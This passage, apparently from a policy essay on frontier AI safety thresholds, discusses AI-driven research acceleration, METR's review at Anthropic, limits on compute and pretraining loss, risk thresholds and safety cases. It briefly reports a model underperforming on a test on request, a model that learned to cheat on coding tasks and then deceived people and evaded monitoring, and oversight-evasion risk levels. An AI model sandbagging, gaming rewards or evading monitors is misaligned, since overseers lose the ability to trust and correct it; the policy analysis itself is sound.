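If computing power still grows only 3-fold, efficiency has to improve by a factor of $81/3 = 27$. Since $27 = 3 \times 3 \times 3$, researchers would have to make three years of efficiency gains in one. This is why Anthropic warns that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

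Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation further. Finding more efficient methods requires both researchers' labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. In a simple economic model that treats the two as equally important,

$$\text{rate of efficiency gains} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, Cotra puts the range at about four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is a much bigger change than hiring ten times as many people. She calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how much research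 is held up by a lack of computing power.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has thresholds for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. It is also Critical if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step between the reasoning models o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, a company whose pace of progress had doubled would be well past High but still far from the fivefold speedup that counts as Critical.

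OpenAI calls the fivefold speed a lagging indicator. The company would know it had met the condition only after about three months at that pace, which would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate. Anthropic can act earlier because an expected doubling also counts, but that expectation is a matter of judgement, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to predict a smaller speedup.

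### Time horizons and what they leave out

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks. It then gives the tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The hours measure how difficult the tasks are for people, and the model may finish much faster.

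METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. By late 2026 its estimate was about four months. But the measurements have become less precise as models have improved. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks were long enough. For some of the longest, METR had only guessed how long a person would need. Anthropic reports that for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

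A 50% success rate is also more useful when failures can be detected. An agent that succeeds half the time at each of ten tasks in a row will complete the whole project about once in a thousand tries if nobody can tell which attempts went wrong. If a program can check every step, the agent can repeat the ones that fail. Most of METR's original tasks were checkable, so the horizon is a better measure of performance on that kind of work than of the ability to choose what to study.

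METR has tried to fill this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. They judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. These scores depend on the taste of METR's staff, whereas a coding test has a right answer. But choosing research directions also depends on taste, so a test with no room for it would miss that skill.

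Models have done much better at reproducing other people's research. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But each paper already provides the question and the method, so a model can pass without being able to judge what is worth studying.

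As Anthropic points out, public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is already speeding up the work of human researchers, which only a company's internal records can show.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR got access to such records in 2026. A small team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team didn't try out the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

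Staff can use unreleased models for research, so a company that checks a threshold only before a release could miss the models that speed up its work the most. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model that appeared to be stronger than anything Anthropic had made public.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

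| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

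The last row could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models matter most. The public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but the newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more likely.

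METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), another said that people now try far more of the experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. One would expect this effect from coding skill without research judgement. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by 20% without AI. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but METR regards the polls as very loose evidence.

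The index is made of benchmarks, so it mostly measures progress on well-specified work, and some of its components are close to saturation. If models were improving quickly at benchmarks and slowly at everything else, the index could show a doubling that hadn't happened more broadly. An outcome-based trigger therefore still depends on indicator tasks, though less. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, at least doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks.

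Readers can't check METR's main conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was still able to disclose where the cuts were and how much its findings depended on them. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

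Anthropic's reason is believable, since describing how to speed up AI research would speed it up. But the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular cut.

### Crossing the line

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. A fuller version that METR read in confidence gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

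No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. When the main estimate could be off by half or more, a company near the threshold can defensibly report that it is above or below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning.

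On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about where the company is heading and the other is about a single model. They also show how far the threshold has moved from the original idea, which was to test a model and then decide what protections it needs.

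Anthropic's plans for a company past this threshold include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, and risk reports that outside experts review. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to take them alone.

### Better measurement or a higher bar

Critics of the changed wording could point to its timing. In February 2026, Anthropic's tests could no longer show that its best model fell short of an entry-level researcher, and five of 16 staff had at first declined to call it unlikely that the model matched one. That month, the company dropped the entry-level researcher threshold from its policy. By July, the replacement test was whether models could do the work of the entire research staff. Anthropic had also weakened what it promised to do when a model reached a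 threshold. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, describes the original promise as one to stop building systems that the company couldn't keep safe.

The more charitable explanation is that the old threshold measured the wrong thing. The survey showed that nobody had a good test for "entry-level researcher", and the danger was always that progress would speed up. Version 2.2 already had a separate, higher threshold for dramatic acceleration, so Anthropic kept that one and removed the lower one. Within months it announced that it had reached the remaining threshold, which would be surprising if it had made the change to avoid reaching it. The announcement would be stronger evidence if reaching the threshold still obliged Anthropic to pause.

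The evidence from METR favours the new wording as a measure of danger. By October 2026 progress at Anthropic had probably about doubled, even though its models still couldn't make the most important contributions to training without people. A threshold based only on whether AI could replace the researchers would not have captured this increase.

The old wording looks better as a warning than Anthropic's critics or defenders tend to admit. In January 2026 Opus 4.5 could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, in the middle of the old two-to-eight-hour range. Nine months later, METR judged that AI was responsible for most of a large acceleration. The coding tasks didn't show that a model could do research unaided, but success on them came shortly before what Anthropic was worried about. One case can't establish that the tasks would give warning again, and METR thinks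 factors other than AI had a large part in the first months of the acceleration.

Anthropic could have kept the lower level alongside the new one. Dropping it made fairly little practical difference, because the company had already adopted the security standard attached to that level and now publishes regular risk reports. But the change removed a public point, well short of a doubling, at which Anthropic had to explain why its models' goals were safe. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that earlier and more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible", but doesn't set any.

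## Alternatives to task thresholds: general measures, risk estimates and safety cases

A developer that writes a task threshold has to guess which skills will be dangerous and which tests will reveal them. OpenAI's cyber tests, for example, left out cryptography, where its models later found weaknesses. Regulators and developers can avoid some of this guessing by measuring a model's general capability, estimating the probability of harm directly, or requiring the developer to show that the model is safe before going ahead.

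### Training compute

Lawmakers have relied mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For a language model, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in its training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup>, while California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model above 10<sup>26</sup>. This one would therefore pass the European threshold but not the Californian one.

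A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and the model can't lower that figure by deliberately doing badly, as Astra did on a test when OpenAI told it to. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about compute and other kinds of threshold. Some liked compute because it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others thought that developers could game it and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. The experts widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

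The worry about fixed compute thresholds was justified. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. If developers become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more dangerous models every year. Lawmakers can keep lowering it, but it will then cover more and more harmless models.

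Compute is an even worse guide to special-purpose systems. Evo 2, the model that generated working bacteriophages, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fifth of the European threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It would have covered Evo 2, but only because someone had foreseen that biological models needed their own threshold.

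### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures what a developer got for its compute. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Testers measure the loss after the first stage, on text that the model has not seen:

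$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the test text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is $e^L$. Suppose the test text has only two tokens:

| Model | Probabilities given to the real tokens | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1/2 and 1/8 | (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39 | 4 |
| Stronger | 1/2 and 1/2 | (0.69 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.69 | 2 |

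A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he therefore proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this let competitors see the company's progress.

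In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

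That admission is the best argument for the measure, because a limit on loss can make developers stop and examine a model before it gains a skill that nobody thought to set a task threshold for. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete.

It is much harder to say where the limit should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of limits, with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards before passing each one, but they left the exact threshold open, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

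In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code. In the fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.7 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and about sixteen months at the later one.

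METR noted that standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown. These laws are formulas fitted to past training runs, and a simple one is

$$L = E + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $a$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants, and $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between $L$ and $E$ by the same fraction. As the gap gets smaller, so do the improvements. A curve that suddenly steepens suggests better methods or data, unless compute also began to grow much faster.

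Some of the change could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test sample is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If longer tokens made GPT-4o's loss look worse than it was, the curve would look too flat in the early years and the recent fall would look too steep.

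### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it alone, mainly because it doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. His examples, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used in its investigation.

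| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It also would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning and other later training produced nearly all of the company's progress in that time, so a limit on loss alone would have given almost no warning of it.

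Kaplan also warns that a developer can change the number by changing how it trains or tests a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable. But if a Z appeared in the test text, the formula would include $-\ln 0$, so the model's loss would be infinite and it would not breach any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

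Even honest developers can get figures that aren't comparable. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 2.77. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has an average loss of 1.39. Manheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit on loss per token would be stricter for Anthropic. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right, since testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters. Testers would also have to agree on a shared text, because each company currently tests on its own code.

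Kaplan's last objection is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because it rewards whatever earns a high score, including cheating. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

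Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods. If efficiency tripled during a year-long pause, the same computers could do three times as much useful training on the day it ended. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, because a delay is valuable and companies could improve the rule later. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

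Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would flag o3, but it would also bring back much of the difficulty that using loss was meant to avoid, since somebody has to choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as evading a monitor. A limit on loss could still be useful as one of several alarms, because an ability that no benchmark covers might trigger it.

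### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits danger directly, by setting a maximum probability for a specified harm. Aviation regulators, for example, require that any failure that would destroy an airliner have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Manufacturers support their estimates with component tests and decades of accident records.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for risk thresholds in AI in 2024. One of their examples is a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it makes the purpose of the safeguards explicit. If the estimate of added risk is right, narrow competence causes neither false alarms nor missed dangers. The estimate would be zero for a model that does well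 on a virology exam but can't help anyone in a laboratory, and high for a program that can only break into hospitals.

The estimate is the difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, doubts that developers can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. A simple calculation shows why. If $n$ groups a year attempt an attack, each has a small chance $p$ of success, and a model multiplies that chance by $m$, the added yearly risk is roughly

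$$n\,p\,(m-1)$$

Suppose that ten groups try each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, so the existing risk is about 1% a year, and that a company may add at most one percentage point. For $m$, we can use the estimate from Active Site's laboratory trial, which was 1.4 with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and pretend that it applies to a whole attack. The central estimate of the added risk is then 0.4 points, which is acceptable. But the range runs from a reduction of about 0.3 points to an increase of 1.6, so we can't tell from the trial whether the model passes. The result also depends on the number of groups, which nobody knows. If thirty try instead of ten, the central estimate triples to 1.2 points and the model fails.

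Asking forecasters doesn't remove the problem. One of the two surveys on biological risk put the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak at 1.5% once AI matched top virologists, and the other put it at 0.2%. The questions weren't identical, but a company with a 1% limit would be over it by the first estimate and far under it by the second.

For this reason Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung don't recommend basing release decisions mainly on risk estimates yet. They suggest that companies agree on an acceptable level of risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities. The risk threshold would explain why a capability threshold is where it is. But the company would still rely on a test of the capability, so the risk threshold would do little to help if that test were misleading.

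A company that estimates its own risk also has an incentive to make the estimate low. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They thought that several parties should set thresholds together, instead of companies or governments alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Most also thought that a company should tell the public when it passes a threshold. The experts didn't agree on how to justify a particular threshold value, or on what else a company should do after passing it.

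The survey is a limited guide. It dates from 2024, and 213 of the 379 people invited didn't take part. It also didn't include a direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, though some participants volunteered doubts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think governments have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because most people exposed to it are not the company's customers or shareholders.

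### Safety cases

A developer using a safety case must show that its model is safe enough before continuing, whereas a threshold usually lets it continue until a test shows danger. The developer might argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm, or that the safeguards would prevent it.

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when Anthropic's models passed the quick biological tests but no one knew whether they could help a novice. A developer using a threshold that requires proof of danger would release such a model with ordinary safeguards, whereas one that must make a safety case would delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. Requiring a safety case reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms. In the earlier invented example, even a model that failed the test could have about a 2% chance of being dangerous. A reviewer who insisted on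 less than 1% would have held back every model, including all the harmless ones, until the developer produced better evidence.

Anthropic moved towards argued cases in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy set out a series of safety levels, each with its own safeguards, and specified what the company would do for two levels beyond its current models. Version 3.0 specifies only the next step because, according to GovAI, Anthropic found the old approach "overly rigid". In place of the levels, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that might add significant risk, and explains why Anthropic decided to go ahead with them. A separate roadmap lists safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments.

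These reports are weaker than a safety case in an important respect, because Anthropic can still release a model when its report concludes that the risk across the industry is too high. Anthropic also dropped its threshold for AI that can do the work of entry-level researchers, which had required it to make an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. The new policy only recommends a "strong argument" to the industry as a whole.

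GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps prompted governments to act, and they don't expect a worrying finding in a report to do the same. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. They note that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company has also removed a significant amount from the report.

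Anthropic's answer is partly that it had a reason not to admit reaching a threshold when doing so would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Its announcement in November that it had met its doubled-rate trigger fits this explanation, since the admission had much milder consequences by then. The defence is also uncomfortable, because it is hard to see why anyone should trust Anthropic to write a flexible argument honestly if it couldn't trust itself to apply a fixed threshold that way.

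Williams and Freund accept the other part of the answer, that a promise nobody will keep is worse than a candid account of what the company will do. The old promise was also less firm than it sounded, because from the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Using that footnote would have given the company a reason to argue that its model added little risk. The reviewers had already thought a pause unlikely, so they saw the new reports as a real gain and the end of the promise as a smaller loss.

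*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A limit on loss does not cover this stage of training. The requirement applies without a capability test to trigger it. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

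The documents have to cover how the company discourages bad behaviour in training, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it, as 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A team member who didn't write the case then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. If staff find a new flaw that undermines the case, they have to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

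The veto makes the trade-off between the two errors easy to see. If each of three reviewers independently has a probability $v$ of rejecting a case, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-v)^3$$

If three reviewers must all approve a safety case, and each independently spots half of the bad ones, together they stop 88% of bad cases. If each also wrongly rejects one good case in ten, together they stop 27% of good cases. They stop fewer bad cases if they tend to make the same mistakes, which seems likely when they read the same documents and work for the same company.

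Critics of flexible arguments could fairly say that OpenAI has no fixed standard for what makes a safety case good enough. Larsen and colleagues have doubts about loss as a measure, but they think it is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is a number. Under OpenAI's guidelines, internal oversight bodies get access to each case, and auditors get enough access to check it. The auditors' access would help if they were independent and could publish their findings. The company plans to publish the results of its investigations into serious incidents, but those results will come only after a run has gone wrong.

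## How to design a task threshold that narrow competence does not mislead

A developer that writes safety cases or limits pretraining loss still has to give its models tasks and interpret the results. It can make those results harder to misread by identifying the harm first and then choosing the test. Hofstadter instead started with an impressive task, chess, and assumed that general intelligence would come with it.

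### Name the path to harm and its scarcest step

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), the policy researcher Holden Karnofsky gives five criteria for choosing a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model with the capability should pose a plausible threat, and the possible damage should be very high. He looks for at least a small but real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Reducing the risk should require difficult safeguards, since developers can adopt easy ones straight away. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be clear enough to design tests from. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in the company.

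A useful description of a threat includes the attacker's skills, budget and deadline. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if it gives that person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

The developer then looks for the step that stops most attackers. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt an attack with three steps, and that 50% can do the first, 40% the second and 1% the third. If the skills are independent, two people succeed. A model that enables everyone to do the first step raises the number who succeed to four. A model that raises the share who can do the third step from 1% to 50% raises the number who succeed to 100, even if it can't help with anything else. The threshold task should therefore test the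 third step.

Experts can be wrong about which step is hardest. In Active Site's laboratory trial, growing cells proved easier than specialists had expected, and choosing pieces of DNA proved harder. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an experiment in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat service, while a control group works without an expert. Researchers can use the transcripts to find where novices get stuck and write quick questions for a model about those points. If the novices fail even with the expert's advice, the developer has reason to doubt that a chatbot would make them dangerous.

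The description should also cover how people would respond. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that is very useful for fraud. Early losses might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the damage became very large. A pandemic would leave much less time to adapt.

### Decide in advance what a narrow success would mean

The developer next states whether the task is a harm task, a stand-in test or an indicator task, and writes down what it would do if a special-purpose system passed. These decisions are easier to make honestly before any system has passed. A company that withdraws a threshold just after its model passes will appear to be avoiding the safeguards, even if its reasons are good.

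The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives two more reasons to set thresholds early. Companies without them may make safety decisions case by case, and safeguards against the worst risks can take a long time to build.

| Threshold task | Type | What to do if a system that can do nothing else passes |
|---|---|---|
| Break out of a hardened browser | Harm task | Add the safeguards anyway |
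| Troubleshoot virology experiments on paper | Stand-in test | Add precautionary safeguards, and test whether novices can use the advice in a laboratory |
| Complete software tasks that take a person several hours | Indicator task | Measure how much the system speeds up AI research |

Karnofsky's cyber thresholds account for narrow competence. One covers a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services. Another covers a model that could greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws, because a model might excel at that without being able to run an operation.

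At this stage testers should also run the test on older models and special-purpose programs that they know to be harmless, to measure how often harmless systems pass. They need that rate to apply Bayes' rule.

### Use fresh, varied tasks and one realistic test

KataGo's users had no idea that it misjudged large rings of stones, because ordinary games didn't reveal the weakness. If a model is weak at a fraction $b$ of the kinds of problem that matter, the chance that tests of $n$ randomly chosen kinds will all miss this is

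$$(1-b)^n$$

If $b$ is 10%, testers who try ten kinds of problem will miss the weakness 35% of the time, and those who try thirty will miss it about 4% of the time. Trying thirty versions of the same problem would be little better than trying one.

The tasks also have to be new to the model, as OpenAI's second set of browser flaws was to Astra. Testers should write some tasks after a model's training cutoff, keep them private and stop relying on them once they become public. They should also try stricter scoring, which showed how little some models understood Winograd schemas.

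At least one test should be as close as possible to the real danger, because written tests alone aren't enough, as Active Site's trial showed. Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest relevant test a developer could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, it might be a trial in which a model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. He cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which a US weapons laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

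A model that passes a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but its developer would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

He would add tests that are easier to run than the limit eval. Each would check an ability a model would need to pass the harder test, so that a fail is reassuring. This is sensible, but it assumes the ability really is necessary, as Hofstadter claimed general intelligence was for chess. Evo 2 generated working viruses even though it couldn't have read an exam question, so a model may not need the knowledge of virology that seems essential for designing a virus. For each supposed prerequisite, the developer should look for ways around it, including specialised tools that a model could operate, and test those too.

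### Set an earlier warning level

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs a warning level that its models will reach well before the threshold. How much lower this should be depends on how quickly models improve. If $T$ is the threshold, $d$ is the time in which models' scores double, $g$ is the gap between tests and $s$ is the time needed to install safeguards, the warning level should be no higher than

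$$W = \frac{T}{2^{(g+s)/d}}$$

Suppose a company sets a threshold at tasks that take a person 40 hours, tests its models every six months and needs another six months to install safeguards. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR earlier estimated, a warning level of 12 hours gives the company enough time. With the late-2026 estimate of four months, the warning level has to be 5 hours. A company that kept the old level would get its warning about five months late.

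Google DeepMind intends its alert thresholds to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress makes the safety margin too small, it may test more often or adjust the thresholds. In April 2026 it added lower, tracked levels, which call for proportionate safeguards. One concerns a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

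Anthropic used to require a sixfold safety margin in its tests, but in 2024 it replaced the margin with informal estimates of how much further training and research would improve a model. It explained that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin. That was true, but a company can more easily skew an informal estimate in its own favor when a release is due. A rough number that it had to revise in public every year would be safer.

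A developer can also run out of warning levels as its models improve. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this by calling for at least one risk level that the model has not yet reached, as METR notes in its comparison of safety policies.

### When to add safeguards

A developer should add safeguards when

$$p \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, $H$ is the harm that the safeguards would be expected to prevent if it is, and $C$ is the cost of the safeguards. The cost includes delays and restrictions on beneficial uses. Karnofsky proposes essentially the same comparison. $H$ has to include harm to everyone, because a company that counted only its own losses would act too late.

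Here is an illustrative example with mostly invented numbers. A company has a written test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. As in the earlier example of a weak test, one in ten models is dangerous, dangerous models pass 90% of the time and harmless ones pass 60% of the time. Without extra safeguards, a dangerous model would add one percentage point to the chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. The safeguards would remove half of that added risk, so

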